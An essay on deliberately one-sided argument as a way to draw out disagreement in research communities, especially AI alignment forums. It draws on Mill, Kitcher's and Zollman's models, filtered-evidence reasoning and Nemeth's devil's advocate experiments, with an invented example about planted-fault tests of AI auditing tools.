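# Deliberately one-sided argument as a way to surface disagreement in research communities

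## What a deliberately one-sided argument is and what it is meant to find

Someone making a deliberately one-sided argument gives the considerations for one conclusion and leaves out or plays down the rest. Barristers argue this way in court because their job is to win. Some researchers instead publish a position in a stronger or less hedged form than they could defend, hoping that people who disagree will write back and say where and why. A joke version of this idea, Cunningham's Law, is that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one.

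Research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, offers unusually visible examples because its researchers do much of their arguing on public websites with comment sections. LessWrong is a forum about improving human reasoning that grew out of the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and AI safety is one of its main subjects. Its team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a stricter sister site. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page on the Alignment Forum from about 2021, put the number of members who could post there without review at 50 to 100. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Its posts range from quick ideas to polished research, and readers' votes move them up the front page. In *Moving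 on from the EA Forum* (2026), the site's departing head wrote that drama drives the most engagement and also leads to the worst comment sections. Drama is different from one-sided argument, but an author who counts replies as a sign of success should keep in mind that drama can draw replies too.

### Four separate choices

Writing a one-sided post involves at least four choices. Readers tend to treat them as one, so people who praise or condemn such posts often have different things in mind.

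An author making a one-sided argument may fully believe the claim and omit the objections, or may only half believe it. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that scientists may properly publish conclusions they don't believe. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who from 1907 to 1912 defended in print the theory that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. Charles Barkla's experiments had already provided evidence against the theory, and he and Bragg exchanged many public letters in *Nature*. Bragg was more tentative in private. In 1910 he wrote to a fellow physicist that the theory seemed the best model for the time being, and added, "I have no right to claim more". A diffraction experiment with crystals ruled the theory out in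 1912.

The case supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Bragg's letter expresses tentative commitment rather than disbelief, and nothing in it suggests that he was arguing to draw out objections. The case does show a field coping well with an advocate who was more confident in print than in his letters. Dang and Bright also limit their claim to scientists addressing other scientists, and hold statements to the public or policy-makers to a different standard. In *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, Plakias (2022) likewise argues, against some other philosophers, that authors need not believe what they publish.

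An argument can be deliberately one-sided whether or not its author says so. Bragg's readers needed no warning, since specialists know to treat a new paper's conclusion as a proposal. A forum post reaches both specialists and newcomers, so many posts open with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident the author is and how to read the text.

One-sided arguments also differ in how they treat opponents. An author can leave out the other side's case without misdescribing it, or can summarize it uncharitably, in a weaker or cruder form than its supporters would defend. Those supporters then have to answer the misstatement or let it stand, whereas they could have ignored an omission.

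The author's last choice is who sees the draft before publication. If the people it criticises see it, they may explain in a few private messages that they don't hold the view it attacks. An author who shows it to nobody, or only to friends who agree, leaves that check until after publication, when it takes up readers' time.

One-sided arguments vary in whether the writer believes the claim, warns readers, represents opponents accurately and consults them, and any combination is possible. A researcher who fully believes that a method is useless can say at the top that the post gives only the case against, quote the method's defenders accurately, send them the draft, and still omit every argument in their favour. Someone who doubts that the method is useless can also write a one-sided post, giving no warning, caricaturing the defenders and consulting nobody. Complaints about caricature or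 concealment don't apply to the first post.

### One claim, written twice

Take an invented example. Researchers sometimes train a known fault into an AI model on purpose and then check whether an auditing tool can find it. Suppose that someone suspects these planted-fault tests of being misleading, because a tool might do well on planted faults and badly on faults that arise by accident. With hedges, the claim might read:

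> Planted-fault tests may, in some settings, give an incomplete picture of how well an auditing tool works. Other methods could be worth exploring.

Without them:

> Planted-fault tests tell us nothing about whether an auditing tool works. People should stop running them.

Someone who thinks the tests are nearly worthless and someone who has built a career on them can both agree with the hedged version, because every test is incomplete in some setting. People would most likely reply by asking which settings the author means or by recommending another method.

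The unhedged version gives the tests' defenders a definite claim to deny. Many readers will object that "nothing" is too strong, which the author already knew. One defender answers that a tool that misses even planted faults will probably miss accidental ones, so the tests at least weed out bad tools. The author could easily have thought of that alone. Another defender has tried a tool on both kinds of fault and got similar results, but never wrote them up. The author was hoping for this reply because it bears on the crux. A crux is a claim that people can't change their minds about without also changing their minds about the main question. Here it is whether success on planted faults predicts success on accidental ones.

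The hedged version fails mostly because it is vague, though, and an author can be specific without exaggerating. An author who writes "I think it 70% likely that the tools which rank highest on planted faults won't rank highest on accidental ones" is expressing doubt, but the person with the unpublished results still knows exactly what to send. A one-sided version has to work better than this one too. If it has an advantage, it is that more people read it or feel moved to answer.

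### Why disagreement stays hidden

A deliberately one-sided argument is worth making only if researchers don't already know where their colleagues stand, and often they don't. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) measured how well researchers knew their colleagues' views in natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language. They asked respondents whether they agreed with each statement in a list and what share of their colleagues would agree. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Two thirds thought that most of the field's published work was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. The sample covered only about 5% of eligible authors and leaned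 towards the United States and Twitter users, which may account for part of these gaps but can hardly account for all of the 30-point one. The responses are also four years old, so they don't show what the field thinks now.

The technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 and got a more mixed result. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents wrongly expected their colleagues to predict artificial general intelligence within five years, but were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. This is plausibly because people can see what their colleagues work on but have to guess at their other views.

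Deference explains some of the ignorance. In *The problem of graceful deference*, a LessWrong post, Tsvi (2025) recalls giving a technical rationale when people asked in 2016 why Tsvi worked on decision theory, the formal study of choice. Tsvi now thinks a better answer would have been that Yudkowsky worked on it and it seemed interesting. If enough people defer like this, one person's view passes for a consensus, and critics have no stated position to attack, only "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". A strongly worded post gives critics a named author and a definite claim, but it can also feed the deference. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, replied that Yudkowsky bore much of the responsibility, having written in a highly confident style without pushing back on the people who deferred. Readers with no reasons of their own can't supply objections, and may simply adopt the view of a confident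 post.

People also keep quiet out of politeness or caution. Michael and colleagues suspect that critics of their field's scientific standards are less willing to speak up in public, though their survey could not test this. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought that unpopular opinions could get a hearing only through "studied moderation of language", and lost ground with almost any departure from it. If he was right, hedging is sensible for dissenters, who might lose their audience without it, but it also makes their dissent easy to miss.

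A one-sided post also reduces the effort of putting an opinion in writing. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of 17 interviews with experts, started from the problem that many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Setting out a whole position can take days, but explaining what is wrong with a paragraph in someone else's post takes ten minutes.

Vague claims hide disagreement because nobody can contradict them, but they can also make people who agree appear to disagree. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group, put a series of statements about alignment to 14 invited researchers and then to readers of the EA Forum. According to CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, forum opinion was most divided on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suspects that the word "neglected" caused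 some of the division, because people who agreed were probably comparing the attention given to the issue with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed were comparing it with common-sense views. An author who overstates an ambiguous claim like this can get fierce replies from people who don't disagree.

### The AI Impacts conversations

In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would turn out safe: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reported that interviewees repeatedly brought up, unprompted, that people with different views of AI risk were not engaging with one another's arguments. The optimists had particular trouble understanding the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),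 a nonprofit whose researchers thought making advanced AI safe was extremely hard. Shah didn't clearly understand why MIRI expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but he expected to find the reasons at least somewhat persuasive if he learned them. Gleave was bothered that he didn't know why others had reached different conclusions. Christiano said that even people who had tried hard to understand MIRI's side mostly hadn't managed it.

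Hanson had debated Yudkowsky early on and had kept publishing criticisms since, with "very little engagement". Hanson complained that people responded instead when a high-status person made a poorly thought-out quip on a conference panel. This is one neglected critic's account, but it suggests that careful writing may go unanswered. It also suggests that being one-sided may not be enough to get a post answered, since Hanson thought the speaker's status drew the replies.

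The interviewers found a very clear crux, whether AI progress will be gradual, by asking ordinary questions, without anyone having to overstate a position. Rohin Shah, summarising four of the conversations in a newsletter, gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. Shah had told the interviewers that the chance of doom would be 70% if capabilities jumped suddenly, but was far more uncertain about that number.

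A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the AI Impacts post noticed that even its friendly summary could mislead. Readers might take "optimist" to mean that these researchers saw nothing to worry about, but a 90% chance of safety leaves a 10% chance that things go wrong. The interviews are also narrow evidence, because AI Impacts chose the five researchers for their optimism, none of them spoke for MIRI, and the field has changed a great deal in seven years.

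### Mill on hearing real opponents

Mill argued that people who can't state the reasons against their opinion have no ground for preferring either side, even if their opinion is true. He thought that learning those reasons from their own teachers was not enough, because teachers put them in their own words and attach the refutation. People need to hear them from sincere dissenters, "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost for them. Where no opponents exist, Mill would have people imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. He thus ranked the devil's advocate, who argues against a position regardless of their own beliefs, second to the sincere dissenter. Psychologists later tested this ranking in experiments.

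Another passage of *On Liberty* comes closer to defending one-sidedness itself. Mill thought that when opinions conflict, each usually holds only part of the truth. As long as popular opinion is one-sided, he thought it desirable that unpopular truth "should have one-sided asserters too", since they are usually the most energetic and the most likely to make people pay attention. His example is Rousseau, whose attacks on civilisation contained more error than the opinions they disturbed, but also truths about simple living and artificial society that those opinions lacked. Mill expected the quarrel to benefit calmer bystanders who hear both sides, not the partisans themselves.

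Mill offers no measurements, and his argument defends only some one-sided posts. It favours advocates of a neglected view, so it does not support an author who exaggerates what most colleagues already think. The advocates he excuses have also overlooked the truths on the other side. An author who sees the counterarguments and leaves them out comes closer to suppressing arguments, which Mill counts among the gravest offences in debate, along with misrepresenting the opposite opinion. A label at the top of the post partly answers the charge of suppression, but it does little for a person whose view the post gets wrong.

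Mill wanted people to thank dissenters for doing a job they would otherwise have to do "with much greater labour" for themselves. A deliberately one-sided post can reverse this, because the author skips the work of looking for objections and readers spend much of the time and attention needed to find, write and read corrections. That may be worthwhile if a ten-minute reply brings out a result that nobody had published. Judging a particular piece means asking what people learned from it that a careful version would have missed, and whose time and attention it took.

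## When one-sided argument helps a group, and how far readers should discount it

Mill expected quarrels between one-sided partisans to benefit the people who watched them. Philosophers and economists have since built mathematical models of how a group can gain from members who are stubborn, biased or self-interested. These models are the best theoretical support for one-sided argument, but most describe people who persist with an unpopular idea, which doesn't require leaving out the evidence against it.

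### Splitting up the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that every chemist in 1787 judged the evidence perfectly. The evidence supports the old phlogiston theory of burning at 51% and Lavoisier's new chemistry at 49%. Then Lavoisier does an experiment that swaps the two numbers, and all the chemists change sides as soon as they hear of it. Kitcher thinks this would be a badly run community, because with the odds so close it would do better to have some people working on each theory. He also thinks it was good for chemistry that Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable. A few geologists likewise kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that it was impossible.

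Kitcher then makes the point exact. Some chemists want to know the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods, only one of which can work. Adding people to a method raises its chance of success, but each extra person adds less. If n people use method 1, it succeeds with probability

p₁(n) = p₁(1 − e^(−kn))

where p₁ is its chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. Method 2 follows the same formula with a lower ceiling, p₂. A group of N chemists does best when the number using method 1 is

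n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 20 chemists, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the group succeeds 49% of the time if everyone picks the better method. If 11 work on that method and 9 on the other, the group succeeds 70% of the time.

Chemists who only want a prize will divide themselves between the two methods without being told to. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, so a crowded method gives each person a small chance. With these numbers, if all 20 chemists use the better method, one who switches to the worse method more than doubles their chance of winning. People stop switching when 14 use the better method and 6 the worse one. The group then succeeds 68% of the time, which is nearly the best it can do.

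This fails if a method makes no progress until many people work on it. Nobody then gains by switching alone, so everyone may stay on the better method, especially in a large community. Kitcher's remedy is for laboratory heads to take their students with them when they switch. He also assumes that the chemists know how promising each method is and how many people are using it, which he admits is an idealisation. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who have criticised the model, prefer one in which scientists explore an unknown landscape of research approaches and learn its shape as they go. Weisberg explains this in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of their project.

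A one-sided post could play the same role as Kitcher's laboratory head by persuading several people to try a neglected approach at the same time. But the model gives no reason to exaggerate. The prize-seekers divide between the two methods because they know the true odds. An author who convinced all 20 chemists that the worse method was the better one would cut the group's chance of success to 29%.

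### Keeping an alternative alive

Real scientists have to find out how promising a method is by trying it. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, built this into a model in 2010, using stomach ulcers as his example. Researchers had suspected since 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, so most researchers turned to stomach acid instead. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the ulcer bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers. In Zollman's account, the scientists who trusted Palmer acted sensibly, but their trust delayed the discovery by decades. Others have since argued that Palmer's study had much less influence, so the story is more useful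 as an illustration of the model than as evidence for it.

Zollman's simulated scientists choose between two methods without knowing that one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In every round, each scientist runs 1,000 trials of whichever method currently looks better, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If an unlucky run makes the better method look worse to everybody, they all drop it, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Scientists who heard from only two colleagues settled on the better method more often than those who heard from everyone, because an unlucky run didn't reach them all.

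Stubbornness gives similar protection. Karl Popper wrote that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", because rival theories can prove themselves only if someone defends the old ones. Zollman tested this by giving some scientists initial beliefs as firm as if they had already seen thousands of trials. Among these stubborn groups, the ones that shared all their results did best. Nobody gave up on a method too soon, and everyone eventually agreed as the data came in. Stubborn scientists who also heard from few colleagues often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. Disagreement helps if it lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

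*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the benefit of sharing less depends heavily on the model's settings. It appears when the two methods are almost equally good and fades when the difference is easier to see. The paper also notes that a real community can rarely tell which settings match its own situation. Temporary disagreement is valuable across a wider range of models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino and colleagues, 2024) argues that it explains why many different habits and group structures improve a group's answers. Zollman has warned against relying on bias to create this disagreement. In a talk at the LSE, he described simulated scientists who do better for being biased, but whose communities can go "from being excellent to being abysmal" after small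 changes in their social structure.

### When confirmation bias helps

*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) simulates scientists with confirmation bias, who trust evidence that fits what they already believe and resist evidence that doesn't. The scientists again choose between methods that succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time, and everyone sees everyone's results. They always accept their own results, but they accept a colleague's only with probability λᵗ, where λ is how likely that result seemed to them beforehand and t is the strength of their bias. If a colleague's result seemed 10% likely, a scientist with t = 0.25 accepts it 56% of the time, and one with t = 0.5 accepts it 32% of the time.

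Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulated groups at each setting, with t going up to 0.75. More biased groups agreed on the better method more often, because people who favoured it kept testing it through runs of bad luck, but they took much longer. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased ones still hadn't after 30,000. A group that has to act soon may do better with less bias, even if its choice is slightly worse.

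In these simulations even a very biased scientist has some chance of accepting any result. When Gabriel and O'Connor had scientists throw out every result that seemed too unlikely, some groups split permanently into two camps. With strong bias of this kind, fewer scientists ended up with true beliefs. Bias made little difference when the problem was easy enough for most unbiased groups to solve.

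Other models find different limits on when bias helps a group. In *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020), sufficiently biased people stop listening to so many others that some become isolated. In *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022), people interpret some ambiguous evidence for themselves. Biased people can then agree only on a conclusion that leans one way or the other, and even impartial interpreters don't learn the truth in the long run. That result is discouraging for alignment forums, where people often disagree about what an experiment shows as well as how it came out.

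The simulated scientists of Zollman and of Gabriel and O'Connor also differ from the writer of a one-sided post in that they never hide a result from the colleagues they report to. Their bias affects what they test and what they believe. A researcher who keeps working on an unpopular method and reports every result resembles the stubborn scientists who helped their groups. A researcher who leaves out the bad results withholds the kind of data that eventually brought those groups to agreement.

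### People arguing in groups

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber come closer to defending one-sided argument itself. According to their argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. People are good at finding arguments for their own side but bad at finding ones against it. This is a handicap for someone thinking alone, but it saves effort in a group because each side can leave the opposing case to people who want to make it. The theory also depends on people judging other people's arguments better than their own. *Popular press account of social benefits of motivated reasoning*, a LessWrong post about Mercier and Sperber's work, quotes an article that says they do and compares the result to a division of labour.

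The philosopher Uwe Peters applies this to science. He argues that a scientist whose values push them towards a predetermined conclusion may reason worse and still make the scientific group more reliable.

Mercier and Sperber draw much of their support from experiments with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. In a typical version, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. They are asked which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

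Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to 143 undergraduates, 32 working alone and the rest in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, but 75% of the groups did. Group size explains part of the difference. If a group succeeded whenever at least one member would have solved the puzzle alone, a little over 40% of groups would have got it right. The remaining gap suggests that people worked out answers together that none of them would have reached alone, although the 40% is a rough estimate because it is based on only three correct individuals.

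The puzzle suits groups unusually well. Once somebody explains why the 7 matters, the others can check the explanation. A claim about which research direction will matter in ten years is harder to check. The students also had all the evidence, were trying to find the answer, and had no reputation to protect.

### How far to discount a one-sided case

A reader can't just add up the points in such a post. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky describes a clever arguer hired to persuade people that a particular box contains a diamond. The arguer tells no lies but mentions only the signs that suggest a diamond. A curious inquirer, by contrast, examines all the signs before reaching a conclusion. Only the inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the box, because the arguer's depends on who paid more.

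The arguer's individual points are still true, which makes it hard to know how to weigh them. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page uses the term for evidence that someone has selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that a reader should update on the fact that this person chose to report this evidence, as well as on the evidence itself. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens another door to show an empty room. The contestant should switch to the remaining door if the host always opens a door with an empty room behind it, but should stay put if the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, even though the contestant sees the same empty room in both cases.

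*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) describes a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, when nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they had decided in advance to report those three flips, the coin is 89% likely to favour heads. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance that the coin favours heads is 6%.

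The same method works for a post. The claim in the invented example about auditing tools was that success on planted faults doesn't predict success on accidental ones. Suppose ten independent considerations bear on this claim, each with a 60% chance of favouring it if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. A reader starts at even odds, then an author publishes four considerations, all favourable.

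Each favourable consideration multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. A reader who takes the post at face value multiplies the odds by 1.5 four times, gets about 5 to 1, and concludes that the claim is 84% likely to be true.

Now suppose the reader knows that the author examined all ten considerations and published every favourable one. The other six must be unfavourable. The odds become 1.5⁴/1.5⁶, or 0.44 to 1, so the claim is only 31% likely despite the four good arguments for it.

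An author might also have room for only four points, and publish exactly four whenever there are enough favourable ones. Readers can then infer only that at least four of the ten considerations are favourable. That would happen 94.5% of the time if the claim were true and 61.8% if it were false, so a reader who knows the author's habit reaches about 60% confidence in the claim. A reader who thinks the author is equally likely to have published every favourable point or stopped at four ends up at 55%.

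The right discount shrinks as the list gets longer:

| Favourable considerations published | Reader takes them at face value | Reader knows these are all the favourable ones out of ten | Reader knows the author always publishes this many if they exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 31% | 60% |
| 6 | 92% | 69% | 79% |
| 8 | 96% | 92% | 93% |

If a claim is false, eight favourable considerations out of ten are hard to find, however keen the author is to find them. dkl9 (2023) similarly argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, a reply to Yudkowsky, that for many false claims even a clever arguer can't make a convincing case, so a convincing case is some evidence that a claim is true.

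The number of points the author considered matters even more. The claim is 77% likely if the four published points are the only favourable ones out of five, but less than 1% likely if they are the only favourable ones out of twenty. Forum posts rarely include that total. Real considerations also overlap and differ in strength, so nobody can calculate a discount this exactly for a real post.

In the comments under the 2007 post, Yudkowsky said that a listener's probability should rise with each point the clever arguer makes, since more may be coming, and drop sharply when the arguer stops. In the invented example, if the author is going to give every favourable consideration, a listener should be at 60% after hearing the fourth and fall to 31% on learning that there is no fifth. Another commenter added, and Yudkowsky agreed, that a run of weak points can lower the probability before the arguer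 stops, because people usually lead with their best points.

Readers can also discount too much. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore anything unwelcome. People who already know a debate well have probably heard their own side's best arguments, so they learn nothing new when the author leaves those out, but they should still weigh the facts in the post. People who are new to the subject and have heard only one side should discount the most, and they are also the least likely to know that they should.

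### Readers who assume the worst

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can get all the relevant facts from people who want to sway the decision. In their model, as in Yudkowsky's example, these people can withhold facts but can't lie. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need to hear from a second side.

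Suppose a seller knows how good a product is and could prove it. If the seller offers no proof, the buyer assumes the worst quality consistent with that silence. A seller with an excellent product will therefore prove it. A seller with a good product will then offer proof too, because the buyer would otherwise assume it was worse than good, and so on down to the worst product. A reader who treats posts this way assumes that an author who gives four favourable considerations has no fifth, and so arrives at 31%. An author with seven therefore has every reason to publish them all.

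For this to work, the buyer has to know what the seller wants and what the seller could prove. Milgrom and Roberts found that hearing from several interested parties doesn't generally make up for lacking this knowledge or failing to think it through. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any fact that one side wants to hide is then a fact that another side wants known. Two researchers promoting rival ways of auditing AI models are not opposed enough, since both may leave out a reason to think that auditing doesn't work at all.

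### Why pay for two advocates

Opposed parties are useful only if they look for evidence as well as present it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why paying two partisans to look for evidence can be cheaper than paying one neutral investigator. They assume the employer can't see how hard anyone worked and can base pay only on the final decision.

In a simplified version, there may be evidence for option A and evidence for option B. Searching for either kind takes effort c and succeeds with probability x. If evidence turns up for only one option, the employer chooses it. If evidence turns up for both or neither, the employer changes nothing.

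Suppose the employer hires one investigator and pays a wage w only if the decision is A or B, since paying for no change would reward doing nothing. An investigator who searches on one side earns the wage with probability x. One who searches on both sides earns it with probability 2x(1 − x), because finding evidence for both options produces a draw, which earns nothing. The second search is worth its effort c only if wx(1 − 2x) is at least c, which is impossible at any wage when x is a half or more.

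Suppose instead that the employer hires two advocates and pays each of them w if their own option wins. When both search, each wins with probability x(1 − x), so each will search if wx(1 − x) is at least c, which is always true if w is high enough. If x is 0.3, the employer can expect to pay at least 3.5c for both searches with the investigator, but only 2c with the advocates.

The argument depends on the employer being unable to reward a good balanced report directly. Forum readers often can, by upvoting a post when they see that its author has found strong evidence on both sides. The neutral investigator's problem then largely disappears, and so does this reason for preferring partisans.

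### Whether a forum supplies the second advocate

Courts make sure that somebody argues each side. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers on opposite sides of a simple question are almost as good as one curious inquirer, and easier to find. Someone who writes a deliberately one-sided post argues one side and hopes that someone else on the forum will argue the other.

One-sided argument sometimes draws out a correction. Commenters on Yudkowsky's own post raised one that he accepted, but the question was abstract, and anyone could find the evidence they needed by thinking about it for a few minutes. Only a few people can raise objections that depend on unpublished results or years of experience. Nobody pays them to read the post, and they may not know it exists. Even a well-known dissenter can't count on an opponent turning up, as Robin Hanson found.

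A long comment thread may be worth little more than a single comment if most of the commenters lean the same way as the author. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a decision-maker never gains from consulting a second expert biased in the same direction as the first. The experts in their model know everything and offer advice without proof, so the result doesn't carry over exactly to a forum where people post data.

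*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008) models an adviser who tries harder to find evidence the more they disagree with the decision-maker, but who also reveals less of what they find. In the model, the decision-maker still does better by choosing an adviser with at least some difference of opinion. On a forum, the person who disagrees most with a one-sided post may research it the most and then write an equally one-sided reply, which readers also have to discount.

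Filtering is harder to correct when a whole community does it in the same direction. Davis's 2019 post describes an imaginary society, built on admittedly made-up assumptions, in which people lose friends and promotions if they mention more than one fact that helps the other side for every three that help their own. Different people mention different facts, so all the unwelcome facts come out, but each is heard only a third as often as the welcome ones. Anyone who trusts such a community to report impartially will drift towards its side, though none of its members has lied. As a partial remedy, Davis suggests being open about what one is leaving out, since readers who know how someone chose their evidence can allow for it. Readers can therefore correct more easily for an author who admits to being deliberately one-sided than for a community that believes itself to be neutral.

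In a later post, *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*, Davis (2023) argues that debate mostly benefits undecided onlookers, because debaters rarely change their minds. So even when a second advocate does appear, an author who publishes an overstatement to find out whether it is wrong is poorly placed to learn from the replies, particularly after defending it in public for a few rounds.

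Davis also objects that choosing what to debate distorts the outcome before the debate begins. There are far more possible claims than anyone could discuss, and choosing one may take more thought than settling whether it is true. If someone posts that planted-fault tests are completely uninformative, the replies will be about whether that is true. Few people will ask which kinds of fault the tests are informative about, which is probably the more useful question.

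Davis does not conclude that people should stop debating. Friendlier discussion may do worse if it misses errors that an opponent would have reason to catch. But debaters have no reason to volunteer evidence that helps the other side, and the other side may never find it independently. If the planted-fault post leaves out a case where its author saw a tool do equally well on both kinds of fault, nobody else may be able to report it.

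## Choosing between a sincere dissenter and an appointed devil's advocate

If no opponent turns up, a group can appoint one. From 1587, the Catholic Church had an official known as the devil's advocate argue against candidates for sainthood, for example by suggesting that their miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional office in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an excerpt from a book on dissent. The Church decided that Hitchens's argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

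Mill would have preferred Hitchens to the official. Whether he was right matters to people who write deliberately one-sided posts, who fall somewhere between the two. Nobody appointed them, but they may not believe everything they write.

### The same words from a sincere and an appointed critic

Nemeth began testing this in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley. Participants sat in fours at a table with partitions between them, and discussed by computer how much compensation someone should get for pain and suffering after an injury. They could choose any of eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to more than $525,000, and everyone chose less than $150,000. A program sent the messages that seemed to come from the other three people. Two of the three always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants thought this dissenter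 was giving an honest opinion and others thought the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but both groups read the same arguments.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a seemingly sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of their original position. Nemeth concludes that appointing a devil's advocate has the opposite of the intended effect. But this result compares a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than having nobody object.

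The result is also less discouraging for someone who wants to surface disagreement, whereas Nemeth wanted people to reconsider their opinions. An author who writes that planted-fault tests are worthless mainly wants defenders of the tests to explain what the tests are good for, and people who are busy defending their first opinion may do that. But the participants listed their thoughts for the experimenter, so nobody knows whether they would have sent them to the advocate.

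Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what people knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same scripted objections every time. In some groups, the accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the rest, the experimenter openly asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the other members either knew that the accomplice believed the objections, knew that the accomplice didn't, or didn't know either way. Everyone then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

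People who had faced the apparently sincere dissenter listed more solutions, and more creative ones on a measure that combined quantity and quality. Nemeth and colleagues found no significant differences among the three kinds of devil's advocate, even though everybody knew that one of them believed the objections. Being asked to argue for an opinion therefore removed the benefit, even when the advocate held that opinion. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is playing a role, because they can't tell how the words relate to the person's beliefs and there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is acting.

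Neither experiment used a sincere dissenter. One used a program and the other an accomplice, and the experimenters varied only what participants believed about them, so the results show how people react to apparent sincerity. An author who exaggerates a half-held view and presents it as sincere might get the same reaction, at least until readers find out. This is a problem for anyone who thinks authors should disclose the exaggeration, because disclosure could weaken the effect.

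Because everyone used the same script, the experiments also can't show whether sincere dissenters think of better arguments, though they probably do. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises research in which people appointed as devil's advocates offered superficial objections because they struggled to argue for things they didn't believe. Sunstein and Hastie argue in *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from their 2015 book about group decisions, that appointed advocates have little reason to press hard, since they have done their job even if the group refutes everything they say. They also think appointing someone has an advantage, because a person told to object is under less social pressure to agree.

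### Groups whose members really disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, divided 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three people already favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at what further information the groups wanted. Groups tend to ask for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. Confidence explained part of this effect, since people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to look at evidence against it.

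Real dissenters bring their own arguments as well as their sincerity, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two, whereas Nemeth's did. But it is closer to the choice a group faces between finding someone who disagrees and telling someone to pretend to.

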